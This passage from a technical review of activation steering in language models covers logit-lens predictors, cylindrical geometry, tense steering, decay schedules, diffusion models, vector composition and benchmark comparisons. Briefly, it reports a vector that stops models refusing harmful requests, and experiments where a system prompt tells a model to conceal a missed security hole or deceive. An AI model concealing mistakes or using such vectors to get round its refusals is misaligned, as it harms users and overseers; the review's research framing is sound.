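Steering worked in 95% of the combinations where the logit lens showed the answer and in 91% of those where it didn't, so the logit lens barely predicted whether steering would work. But steering failed so rarely that there was little variation to predict.

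The sharper conflict with Billa is over layers. Nadaf's vectors usually worked best in early layers, while the logit lens usually showed nothing until layer 22 or later. In the Llama base model, adding the capital-city vector at layer 4 gave 88% correct answers, but the logit lens never ranked the correct token in its top ten for more than 5.6% of prompts. Applied to the vectors themselves, the logit lens gave mostly unrelated word fragments, even for very effective vectors. Nadaf concludes that such a vector acts as an instruction to the later layers rather than containing the answer.

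A difference in scoring probably exaggerates the gap. Steering counted as successful if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the first few tokens (five for most tasks), but the logit-lens test used only the next token. A model that answers "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test but might fail the logit-lens test. One result suggests that this happened often. After steering with the capital-city vector, the model got 88% right, but the logit lens still ranked the correct token in its top ten for at most 7.8% of prompts. The logit lens at the last layer gives the model's own next-token predictions, so if Nadaf's check included that layer, the steered model rarely gave the capital as its next token.

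Nadaf also checked whether the answers were present in a form that the logit lens can't show. Correcting for differences between layers revealed almost nothing new. A small neural network trained to find the answer succeeded in 5 of the 10 unexplained cases, so in those cases the information was present in nonlinear form. Three of the other five involve the colours of objects. There are few colours to guess from, so a control network trained on shuffled answers did at least as well as the real one, and the test had little chance of finding anything.

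Nadaf also ran 4,032 transfer tests, each applying a vector built from one phrasing of a task to another phrasing. The tests covered all 56 ordered pairs of eight phrasings in every task and model. Most vectors transferred well. The similarity between the two phrasings' own vectors was almost useless for predicting success, explaining at most an additional 1.1% of the variance after accounting for the task. How well the vector worked on its original phrasing predicted success much better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

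### An experiment that could decide

Billa and Nadaf tested vectors that do different jobs.

| | Billa | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | Prompts with one answer minus prompts with other answers | Prompts with worked examples minus prompts without |
| Aim | The same token every time, such as "Paris" | The right answer to each prompt |
| Strength | The plain difference | Best of several, from 0.5 to 5 times the difference |
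| Score | Probability of the next token | Answer within the first few tokens |
| Best layers | Late | Mostly early |

A vector for "Paris" has to favour one token, so it makes sense that it works best close to the output. With a vector for "name the capital", the right token depends on the country, and the later layers must look it up. Todd and colleagues saw the same pattern, with their function vectors losing most of their effect in late layers.

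To test whether this explains the disagreement, you could build both vectors from the same model and use one set of prompts about capitals, all with single-token answers. You would add each vector at every layer over the same range of strengths and score only the next token, for both steering and the logit lens. If the task vector worked early and the "Paris" vector only late, Billa and Nadaf would both be right about their own vectors. If the task vector's early effect disappeared, the scoring would explain the disagreement. If the "Paris" vector also worked early once it was strong enough, output alignment would matter less than Billa suggests.

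### Why one vector suits some inputs and not others

All these predictors describe whole behaviours, concepts or tasks. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* tries to explain why a vector works on one input and fails on another. It keeps the assumption that concepts are directions but allows the directions to overlap.

Suppose that making a particular answer polite means moving its activation by (3, 0). This change might consist of (2, 1) from politeness and (1, −1) from formality, which add up along the first coordinate and cancel along the second. The total change defines the "central axis" in the hypothesis.

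A real steering vector is an average over many examples, so it usually misses the axis of any single input. The vectors (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5) both miss it by about 9 degrees, the first towards politeness and the second towards formality. According to the hypothesis, the first makes the text polite sooner, while the second delays or suppresses politeness.

In a real model, a vector can deviate from the axis in thousands of directions. The hypothesis reduces these to a plane perpendicular to the axis, called the normal plane. This plane contains the off-axis part of the target concept and the main off-axis direction of the other concepts. The range of directions in the plane that favour the target is called the sensitive sector. The cylinder is named for the axis and the directions around it. Each input has its own axis, plane and sector, so a fixed vector can fall inside the sector for one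 input and outside it for another.

If you know an input's axis, you can measure how far a steering vector strays from it. But the paper proves that you can't always tell whether it strays in a helpful direction. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same change, and which direction is helpful depends on the mixture.

The test for cylinders in Gemma 2B used vectors optimised for each input at 20 different lengths. On average, one direction accounted for 79% of the variance in these vectors and three directions for 95%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every search started from a scaled copy of the same difference vector, so you would expect one direction to dominate. The loss, which measures how far the model is from producing the target text, varied by 6.05 along the axis but by only 0.51 around it. With random directions,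 the figures were 1.59 and 0.07. The sectors therefore seem to be real, but they affect the loss much less than moving along the axis does.

A more direct test used 100 concepts. The researchers split each steering vector into a part along the input's axis and a part perpendicular to it, then shrank the perpendicular part. After this change, the target concept and corrupted text both appeared only at higher strengths, so the perpendicular part evidently makes steering both more potent and more damaging. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a similar pattern in sparse-autoencoder features: those with many similar neighbors trigger refusal at a much lower strength than isolated ones.

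The test of unpredictability compared pairs of inputs. If the axis determined the sector, inputs with similar axes should need similar strengths before the concept appears. The correlation between similarity in axis and similarity in required strength was −0.034 in Gemma 2B and 0.019 in one layer of Qwen2.5 14B, both indistinguishable from zero. This fits the hypothesis of unpredictability, but errors by the AI judge or poor estimates of the axes would also weaken the correlation.

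The proof rules out only predictions based on the axis and the steering vector. You can learn more by measuring how the model responds. Gao and colleagues did this when they predicted the effect of weak steering from each prompt's sensitivity.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, used activations recorded just after steering began to predict whether it would succeed. They generated 1.4 million steered texts from three small models, covering 150 concepts, and labelled each as too weakly steered, successful or too strongly steered. They trained a classifier on activations from the first six tokens, compared with the unsteered model's activations for the same tokens. With mean-difference vectors, it achieved an F1 score of about 0.72, averaged over the three outcomes, on concepts absent from its training data. The direction of the change in activations was more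 informative than its size.

This doesn't refute the cylindrical hypothesis, because outcomes in these tests varied more between concepts than between prompts, and the classifier was best at recognising excessive strength. The classifier is still useful for deciding which strengths to try first. When Fan and colleagues used it this way, they found about 98% of the successes of an exhaustive search while generating 11% as many tokens.

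### Features that curve or change direction

Under the cylindrical hypothesis, each concept is still a straight line, which fails for weekdays because they lie on a circle. The seven steps from each day to the next form a closed loop, so they average to zero even though each step is clear on its own.

A straight path between two days is also a problem. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 22% as far from the centre as the days are, and no day lies near it. A path along the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to a model's activations and reports that steering along it produces more natural transitions in the output than steering along straight lines does.

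Noisy examples also lower agreement, so low agreement doesn't prove that a feature is curved. Granularity is more informative. On a circle, different instructions for the same starting day should give the same direction, and the direction should turn as the day changes. Robertson and colleagues found this combination to varying degrees in ordinary concepts. Better ways of averaging the examples helped mainly where granularity was low, which suggests that using a single vector is the limitation for some concepts. However, a direction that varies with the input could also mean that several separate features contribute to the concept, without a smooth curve connecting them.

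### From correlation to cause

Good separation might make steering work, or a third factor might cause both, such as how well the model already performs the task. In Nadaf's experiments, accuracy without steering or examples correlated with accuracy under steering at 0.72 to 0.87. In Billa's, the logit lens rarely showed the right answer on prompts the model got wrong. If a model already encodes the answer, its activations may be well separated and it may also be easy to steer towards that answer.

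*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* offers the causal explanation that separation shows how accurately the examples have recovered the true direction of a behaviour. In artificial data with a known direction, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the accuracy of the recovered vector. But the researchers built those data from a single direction plus noise, so less noise improves both. The result shows that the explanation can work where such a direction exists, but not that real behaviours have one. The paper also warns that an unknown third factor could be responsible.

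Braun's comparison of training prompts comes closer to an experiment. Adding instructions or worked examples greatly increased the agreement between activation differences, and with some prompts ten pairs were enough to fix the vector's direction almost completely, but steering didn't improve. This is probably because every pair shared the same instructions, so the agreement reflected their wording as well as the behaviour. Agreement predicts success when the type of prompt stays the same, but raising it is not enough to make a vector work.

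A stricter test would take one behaviour, choose subsets of its examples with high and low agreement, and rescale the resulting vectors to equal length before steering. Differences between behaviours, or the weaker effect of a shorter vector, could then not explain the results. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a related control for function vectors. It gives the model a prompt with shuffled answers, then either adds the vector, scaled to the natural difference between activations on shuffled and correct prompts, or inserts the activation from the correct prompt. If only an oversized vector changed the answer, its success would be weak evidence about how the model normally performs the task.

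## Experiments with freely generated text

With a two-option question, experimenters can measure the effect of steering as one number at one position. In freely generated text, the property may appear in a single word or in every sentence. No single logit captures this, so a classifier or another language model has to score the finished text, and a scorer that checks only for the property can give nonsense the highest score. The program also usually adds the vector again at each new token, so an offset that suited the first word is still applied at the two-hundredth, even if it no longer suits the text.

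When steering fails in freely generated text, the vector may be wrong, the program may add it at the wrong time or too often, or the score may misrepresent the text. In Raj's experiment with open-ended questions, hallucination rose whichever way the vector pointed, and the results don't show which of these causes was responsible. Experiments that change one of these factors and keep the others fixed are more useful.

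### Steering the tense of a sentence

Grammar is a convenient test because anyone can check the result. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B towards a tense (past, present or future) or an aspect (the difference between "drives", "is driving" and "has driven"). They computed a direction for each from 1,543 labelled sentences and added it at one layer during every generation step. The models had to write a random sentence, copy a sentence after two examples of copying, or put a sentence into another tense or aspect after similar examples.

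The researchers scored each output by running it through the unsteered model and using linear classifiers to read the tense and aspect from the activations. To count as a success, an output also had to contain a verb and avoid excessive repetition. At the best layer and strength, random sentences had the intended tense 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen, but the intended aspect only 66% and 51% of the time. On the two tasks with examples, which often call for a different form from the one the vector steers towards, success rates ranged from 18% to 73%. The vectors had to be 5 to 25 long in Llama and 100 to 250 in Qwen, probably because Qwen's activations are longer.

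These scores don't detect changes in meaning. When Klerings and colleagues steered Llama towards the present tense, it answered three different requests for a sentence with lines that all began "I am a 25-year-old". When they asked it to copy "He has thought about this" and steered towards the past, it wrote "He had not thought about anything else." The classifiers would find no error here because the tense is right and the aspect is still perfect, but the meaning has changed. The vector may have carried other features that tend to accompany a tense, or the steering may have gone on for too long.

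A set of examples checked by hand points to the second explanation in at least some cases. Here the vector stayed the same, and only the tokens that received it changed. This is what happened when Llama had to copy "It is snowing." while the vector pushed towards the past:

| Where the program added the vector | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Only the last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
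| The generated token before the verb | It was snowing. |
| The first generated verb token | It is snowing. |
| The latest token at every generation step | It was a day… |

The model chooses between "is" and "was" from its activation at "It", so adding a vector at the verb is too late to change the tense. Adding it at every step does change the tense, but it also affects the words after the verb, and the sentence drifts off topic. Klerings and colleagues tested this on only three examples per task, for two tenses. But the vector and the prompt were the same in every row, so the bad ending in the last row must come from when the vector was added.

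### Strength that fades

Adding the offset at every step can also make a model repeat one word. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) steered Gemma 2 2B with a sparse-autoencoder feature linked to step-by-step reasoning. At a high constant strength, the model wrote "Since Since Since". Under greedy decoding, a vector that makes "Since" by far the most likely first word may well make it the most likely second word too.

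Xie's remedy is to let the strength fall with the number t of tokens already generated:

α(t) = α · [1 / (1 + ωt)]^k.

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 2 by the eleventh. Xie also rescales each steered activation to its original length. On school maths problems, this worked better than a constant strength or a slower decay, but almost the same gain was possible without any vector. The table shows the share of problems whose output contained the correct answer anywhere.

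| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.4% |
| Mean-difference vector | 13.0% | 58.7% |
| Starting the answer with "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) | 16.4% | 58.2% |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| Starting the answer with "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) | 18.4% | 51.6% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 69.7% |

The mean-difference vectors consistently made the 2B model begin with "If" and the 9B model begin with "First", and writing those words by hand had a similar effect, even when steering reduced accuracy. On an easier set of word problems, the 9B model's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 56.0% with the vector and to 57.4% with "First". Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the opening word, which the model then builds on, so steering can stop almost immediately and keep most of its effect.

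Steering can't stop early if every token must have the property. Xie steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B at a constant strength to make it write only in lower case. The mean-difference vector succeeded on 95.6% of prompts, compared with 80.0% for a plain instruction. With a vector for JSON, a structured data format, every output began with "fastjson". The vector reached 97.6%, and putting the opening word in the prompt worked less well, so the vector must have affected more than the start of the output.

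### Fixed vectors and set-points in conversation

Set-points stop shifting an activation once it is on the desired side of a boundary. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares a fixed vector with steer-to-target and mirror projection in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. The steering had to counteract a malicious instruction in the system prompt, either to hide a mistake from an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review, or to be dismissive towards someone in distress. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion and gave a separate score for coherence.

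On single answers, the three methods were hard to tell apart. At their best settings in Llama, honesty scores ranged from about 62 to 77 with coherence of 87 to 89, and compassion scores from 71 to 78 with coherence of 87 to 95. Two checks that didn't use a judge, one based on sentence embeddings and the other on the unsteered model's cross-entropy, favoured the same layers. A tournament of paired answers also supported the chosen strengths, but it used the same judge and would share its biases. The fixed vector was much more sensitive to the exact layer and strength.

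In longer conversations, the researchers let a steered copy of the model talk to an unsteered one, for five turns about the concealed mistake and for ten turns with the distressed user. All three methods kept the model honest or compassionate throughout, but the fixed vector produced the most repetition and mirror projection the least. Repetition increases in any long conversation, even without steering. In the honesty conversations, the model steered with mirror projection repeated itself about as much as an unsteered model with an honest prompt.

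The coherence score did not reflect this repetition in the honesty conversations, where all three methods scored close to the honest model. The score covers fluency, structure and grammar, so repeating a well-formed sentence a turn later need not lower it. In the compassion conversations, coherence did fall over the ten turns with the fixed vector. All three methods used the same direction, so the repetition depends on how the program applies that direction.

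A set-point can go wrong if its boundary is misplaced. In Llama, activations from ordinary text, such as general-knowledge questions, fell near or below the honesty boundary. Steer-to-target therefore moved many of them to the honest average or beyond, and the model did worse on general tests. Mirror projection changes activations near the boundary only slightly, and it preserved general ability best. The fixed vector lowered scores on all three general tests.

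The honesty direction also worked outside the situations it was derived from. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with steer-to-target and to 75.5% with mirror projection. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice lowered the score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and the same two methods then raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%. Both scores are well above the one before fine-tuning, so the vector did more than reverse the drop.

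In *Among Us*, impostors win by deceiving their crewmates. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with steer-to-target and to 80% with mirror projection. The win rate doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the text. However, some of the impostors' extra losses may be due to weaker play, since steer-to-target also harmed Llama's general ability.

### Models that don't write from left to right

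An ordinary language model cannot change a token once it has chosen it. A diffusion language model starts with fully corrupted text and refines all positions in parallel over many steps. Because no word comes first, the best time to steer a property of the text depends on when that property forms during refinement.

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, measured this in four such models with between 124 million and 8 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders to track the features for topic, sentiment and style from step to step. In the small model MDLM, the topic features reached half their growth after 2% of the steps, while the sentiment features needed 23%. In DREAM, all the growth came in the last quarter of the steps, possibly because DREAM started from the weights of a left-to-right model.

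They then divided the steps into blocks and made the steering strength in each block proportional to the share of growth that happened there. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose steering with strength α at step t has an effect sα and causes damage ½cα², where s and c can differ between steps. For a given total effect, the total damage is smallest when α is proportional to s/c. If there are four steps with equal c and the property responds only at the first, a constant schedule does four times as much damage as steering the first step alone, because the other three steps add damage without adding to the effect.

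In MDLM, the adaptive schedule kept almost all of the effect of constant steering and raised perplexity less. When Zhou and colleagues steered one property at a time, the classifiers' average confidence that the property was present was 89.1%, compared with 89.5% for constant steering, and perplexity was 60 instead of 86 (46 without steering). In SEDD, a model of similar size, switching from constant to adaptive steering lowered perplexity from 84 to 49, but it also lowered confidence from 98% to 89%. In DREAM, the adaptive schedule brought no improvement when they steered several properties together.

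At equal confidence, the adaptive schedule gave better text than the constant one in 82% of comparisons across all four models. At equal quality, it gave higher confidence in only 47%, so its advantage is less consistent than the first figure suggests. In three of the four models, the calculation correctly ranked the properties by how much they would benefit, with the greatest benefit for the property whose growth was most concentrated and the smallest for the one whose growth was most even. With three properties per model, the chance of getting all three orders right by luck is only 1 in 216.

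Steering these models can also produce broken text that scores well. When Zhou and colleagues steered LLaDA towards several properties at a constant strength, perplexity improved from 7.1 to 5.3 while the judge's fluency rating fell from 3.6 to 2.2 out of 5. The text had become repetitive, which made it easy to predict, as with the word-list bonus in *FUDGE*. They therefore relied on the fluency judge for LLaDA, after checking that its ratings agreed with the human consensus 73% of the time. In DREAM, classifiers were 96% confident that the intended properties were present, but the texts' average fluency was 1.3, so the classifiers' confidence alone would have made the steering look successful.

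### Vectors from just before the behaviour begins

Choosing a better time to add a vector can't make up for a poor vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* keeps the steering procedure fixed and changes only the text and token positions used to compute the vector. It tests 20 target behaviors in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including mentioning coffee, writing with many emojis, refusing a request and giving nonsensical answers. An AI judge counted an output as successful only if it showed the target behavior and was readable. A second judge's ratings showed the same overall pattern.

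| Text that supplied the activations | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, no answer | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Vectors taken from text that shows the behaviour most plainly, such as an answer full of emojis, were among the worst. The best ones came from the last token before the answer, when the model has already processed the instruction. This fits the result for tense, where adding the vector worked best just before the verb.

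Style is a difficult test of this idea because a model halfway through a cheerful answer is also about to write more cheerful text. The researchers therefore used 16 tasks with short answers, such as giving the opposite of a word. Once the model has written "small" as the opposite of "big", it has no more of the answer to write. Vectors taken from just before the answer worked far better than vectors taken from text that contained the answer.

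In another test, they took vectors from texts with both an instruction and an answer, and removed the component along a direction found just before answers. The success rate fell from 52% to 31% in Gemma 2 9B, from 53% to 33% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 23% to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that answer-based vectors work partly because they contain the same preparation. This is weaker evidence than the word tasks provide, since any two vectors that produce the same behaviour probably share a useful direction, and removing it would weaken either one.

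An activation from just before the answer also contains information about the question and the chat format. To remove this information, the researchers run the model on a matched text without the instruction or examples and subtract the resulting activation. For the target "dog", both texts might end with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", but only the original has earlier answers about dogs. This method, called tail subtraction, gave the following success rates when they averaged the activations.

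| Model | No subtraction | Subtracting ordinary negative examples | Tail subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.8% | 60.1% | 86.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 34.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 72.5% |

Much of the apparent limit on steering these models evidently comes from the vectors usually used. The absolute figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best of many layers and strengths using the test questions themselves. When they chose these settings on separate questions, vectors taken from before the answer still worked better than those taken from answers alone.

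### Which traits work, and whether they transfer

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested the largest set of traits in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They built 36 vectors for writing preferences and tested them on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. To build each vector, they averaged activations over the tokens of finished answers with the trait and subtracted the same average for answers without it, so taking activations from better token positions might have improved some of the vectors. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100.

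In both models, the ten most effective vectors included those for bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. The ten least effective included those for rhyme, screenplay style, tweet style, third-person narration and question-and-answer structure. Emojis worked well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering suits traits that affect the whole text and that the model often produces anyway. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, whereas a fixed vector is applied equally at every word. Rhyme also depends on earlier word choices, which steering one token at a time does not take into account.

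The researchers had built and tuned the vectors on short general questions, such as why exercise is good for you. They then tested whether the vectors transferred to summaries and e-mails. Many traits became weaker, more often in summaries than in e-mails. Second-person narration and headings transferred badly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger.

The scoring changed along with the task, so this is weaker evidence than it looks against the assumption that one direction works for every input. GPT-4.1 mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o scored the summaries and e-mails from −2 to 2. Tweet style could have improved because it suits a summary, or because GPT-4o is less strict about what counts as a tweet. Scoring both sets of texts with both models would show how much of the change comes from the scoring.

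### Whether offsets add up

Subbiah and colleagues also combined vectors. For pairs of traits, they went back to the short questions, so the judge and the type of task were the same as for single traits. They tried five ways of combining the vectors:

| Method | Qwen: change in trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum after removing overlap | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
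| Separate layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the changes are relative to steering with one trait. Every method weakened the traits, and one trait often dominated the other. With four traits, most methods left the summaries and e-mails with neutral or negative trait scores.

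Part of this loss comes from the arithmetic of averaging and would occur even if the traits' effects added up perfectly. The average of two unit vectors at right angles pushes along each vector's direction only half as far as the vector would alone, and the average of four pushes only a quarter as far. The average is also shorter than a single vector, half the length when there are four, which explains why coherence rose as Subbiah and colleagues averaged more unit vectors.

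The first two methods mostly avoid this dilution, but they produced largely incoherent text. Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each vector to be as strong as the coherence limit allowed, so adding another was likely to exceed it. *SYNC* (2026) describes the same problem with persona vectors, whose sum moves the activation so far that you can safely combine only a limited number.

Vectors can also combine poorly because they overlap. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert" in Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". If the vectors have unit length, the sum of the first pair has a component of only 0.55 along each vector, while the sum of the second pair has 1.46. Real vectors also differ in length. At one layer, the longest of five was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it would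 tend to dominate a plain sum.

Their alternative combines the traits' directions into one subspace and rotates once within it. It changes only tokens whose activations point away from at least one of the desired traits, and it adds a small extra offset to strengthen weak traits. They compared this with summed CAA vectors on five conversational tones and five traits such as empathy, humour and deception. The table gives the average gain over unsteered text in three models, on a scale from 0 to 10.

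| | One at a time | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits, summed vectors | 1.22 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Traits, rotation | 2.09 | 1.91 | 1.73 |
| Tones, summed vectors | 2.22 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Tones, rotation | 2.51 | 1.12 | 0.48 |

With the traits, the sum lost most of its effect and the rotation kept most of it. But the rotation acts at every layer and CAA at only a few, so the geometry may not explain the whole difference. With the tones, both methods lost about four fifths of their effect. It is hard to write an answer that is both expert and concise, and no way of combining vectors can remove a conflict between the properties themselves.

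Some of the decline may also come from the scoring. Every tone appears equally often in the sets of one, two and three, so the average score of unsteered text should be the same for each set size. For Llama 3.2 3B, it rose from 3.8 with one tone to 5.1 with two and 5.2 with three, which suggests that the judge's ratings depended on how many tones it had to rate. A higher starting score leaves less room for steering to improve it.

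Adding vectors together has worked in some cases. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, combined a vector for the output language with one that stops the model refusing harmful requests, in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They added the language vector early in the network and the other near the middle. On average, every model did better with the two vectors than with written instructions for both. Written instructions are a fairly weak baseline for the harmful requests, because models trained for safety often refuse such instructions.

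Combining a language with short answers was less reliable, and usually worse than written instructions. Kang and colleagues suggest that success depends on the vectors being at right angles, since the language and conciseness vectors overlap slightly in late layers. But they added these vectors in early and middle layers, where the overlap was close to zero. The way they scored conciseness may explain the result better. The score compares the number of tokens with that of unsteered text, and some languages need more tokens for the same content. An answer with half the content scores zero if its language needs twice as many tokens.

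Their list of successful examples also includes a German answer about vaccines with the phrase "Kein Infektion", a basic grammatical error. The judge for relevance and coherence could give full marks to any clear and meaningful answer, so small errors like this needn't lower the score.

*First-Order Steering* (2026) reports a new type of vector that can still be combined by addition, but the evidence for ordinary vectors remains mixed. A strict test of addition requires measuring two vectors separately and together, at the same strengths, while the text is still readable. Ghasemi and colleagues chose a new strength for every combination, and Kang and colleagues compared the combined vectors mainly with prompts. When Subbiah and colleagues used separate layers, they kept both vectors at full strength and compared the result with each trait alone. However, much of the text was too incoherent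 to show whether the effects would have added up at lower strengths.

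## Comparisons between steering methods

One steering method can outperform another because it was given more examples, because more layers and strengths were tried for it, or because its outputs were allowed to be less coherent. A fair comparison gives every method the same examples, tries about the same number of settings for each, and scores them on inputs that weren't used to choose those settings. It also compares methods at the same level of coherence. Suppose one method makes 80% of answers polite at a coherence of 50 out of 100, and another makes 60% polite at a coherence of 90. To find out which is better, you would have to weaken the first until its coherence is also 90, then count the polite answers again. Side effects, such as complying with more harmful requests, need to be matched in the same way. The main comparisons control only some of these factors.

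### Five hundred concepts on one scale

Much recent work uses the benchmark from *AxBench*. For each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, the researchers took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the automatic labels of sparse-autoencoder features. GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that bring in each concept, and the researchers added 72 ordinary answers for contrast.

In the test, the steered model answers ten general instructions at 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens. Five instructions serve to choose the strength for that concept, and the other five give the final score. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (a), relevance to the instruction (b) and fluency (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

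score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. A good answer that leaves out the concept therefore scores 0, as does nonsense about the concept. An average of 0.24 could mean that about one answer in eight is perfect and the rest score 0.

The table shows averages over the two layers of each model. The last column shows how well the same method detects the concept in a text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

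| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA (small trained addition to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Mean difference | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
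| First principal component | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Prompting leads overall only because of its results on the larger model, which presumably follows instructions better. LoReFT does equally well on the smaller model. LoReFT changes activations, although the benchmark classifies it as fine-tuning, so the ranking doesn't show that activations are a poor place to intervene.

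Once trained, ReFT-r1 steers exactly as the mean-difference method does, by adding a fixed vector at one layer. Both vectors come from the same examples, yet ReFT-r1 scores more than twice as high. Much of the weakness of mean-difference steering on this benchmark must therefore come from the vector it uses rather than from steering by addition. For the mean difference, the benchmark averages activations over all the tokens of texts that contain the concept, which is close to the method that did worst in *Where Steering Signals Come From*.

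The linear probe detects concepts as well as any method but is nearly useless for steering. Sparse autoencoders also show a gap between detection and steering. They are at a disadvantage because they use no labelled examples and depend on automatic labels, which are often shallow. But when the researchers used the training examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

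### How the ranking has changed

Prompting has remained a stable baseline. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting baseline on Gemma 2 9B, with prompts averaging 93 tokens, and reported a score of 1.079. Methods that score below prompting have improved, mostly through training.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained their method to imitate prompting. They had a model write an answer under a steering prompt, then ran the same answer through the model without that prompt. The difference in activations at each token shows what the prompt was doing there. In Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt for sycophancy changed some tokens strongly and left others almost alone, which neither a fixed vector nor a set-point reproduces. Their method therefore computes a strength for each token from its activation:

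h′ = h + α · max(w · h + b, 0) · v,

where training sets w, b and v. It did better than earlier activation methods and compared favourably with prompting on the benchmark. It can overtake the prompts it imitates because a judge can first remove the answers in which prompting failed. That also means it needs a working prompt, a judge and a training run, so it has had far more help than the prompting baseline.

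*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a plain offset, or "shift adapter", for each of the 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B, and these offsets steered nearly as well as LoRA. In *AxBench*, a vector trained only to make the example answers more likely had scored 0.03, the worst result of all. That low score was probably due to how the vector was trained rather than a limit on learned offsets. The shift adapter had a small tuning advantage in the newer comparison, with six learning rates tried against four for LoRA, but the rate for each concept was chosen using only the other 499.

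The case for sparse autoencoders is weaker than the full title of *Steering LLMs?* suggests ("Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines"). The paper matched features to the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches among features with a measurable effect on the output. These features came close to LoRA's score but stayed below prompting. This shows that an autoencoder contains good steering vectors for some concepts, but the features determined which concepts were tested. Someone who wants to steer usually starts with a concept and needs a feature for it. The original benchmark also chose a strength for each concept, not one strength for all features as the paper describes, so a shared strength can't explain the improvement.

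Scores from different sets of concepts aren't comparable, even with identical scoring. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered outputs towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale that runs from remembering to creating. CAA scored 0.752 on "understand", three times the average score for the mean difference in the original benchmark. The paper's own method scored 1.399 on "evaluate", but no method reached 0.51 on "remember", because the model tends to elaborate.

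### Mean difference against other directions

Comparing whole methods leaves open which part of each one matters. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, changed only the way of computing the vector and kept the examples, the layer and the place in the network the same. They also proved that the mean difference is the best possible vector in one sense: it minimises the average of

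‖h⁺ − (h⁻ + v)‖²,

the squared distance between the activation for a desired answer and the shifted activation for the opposite one. This is the familiar fact that an average minimises squared error. It doesn't show that the closest activation gives the best output, since some directions affect the output far more than others.

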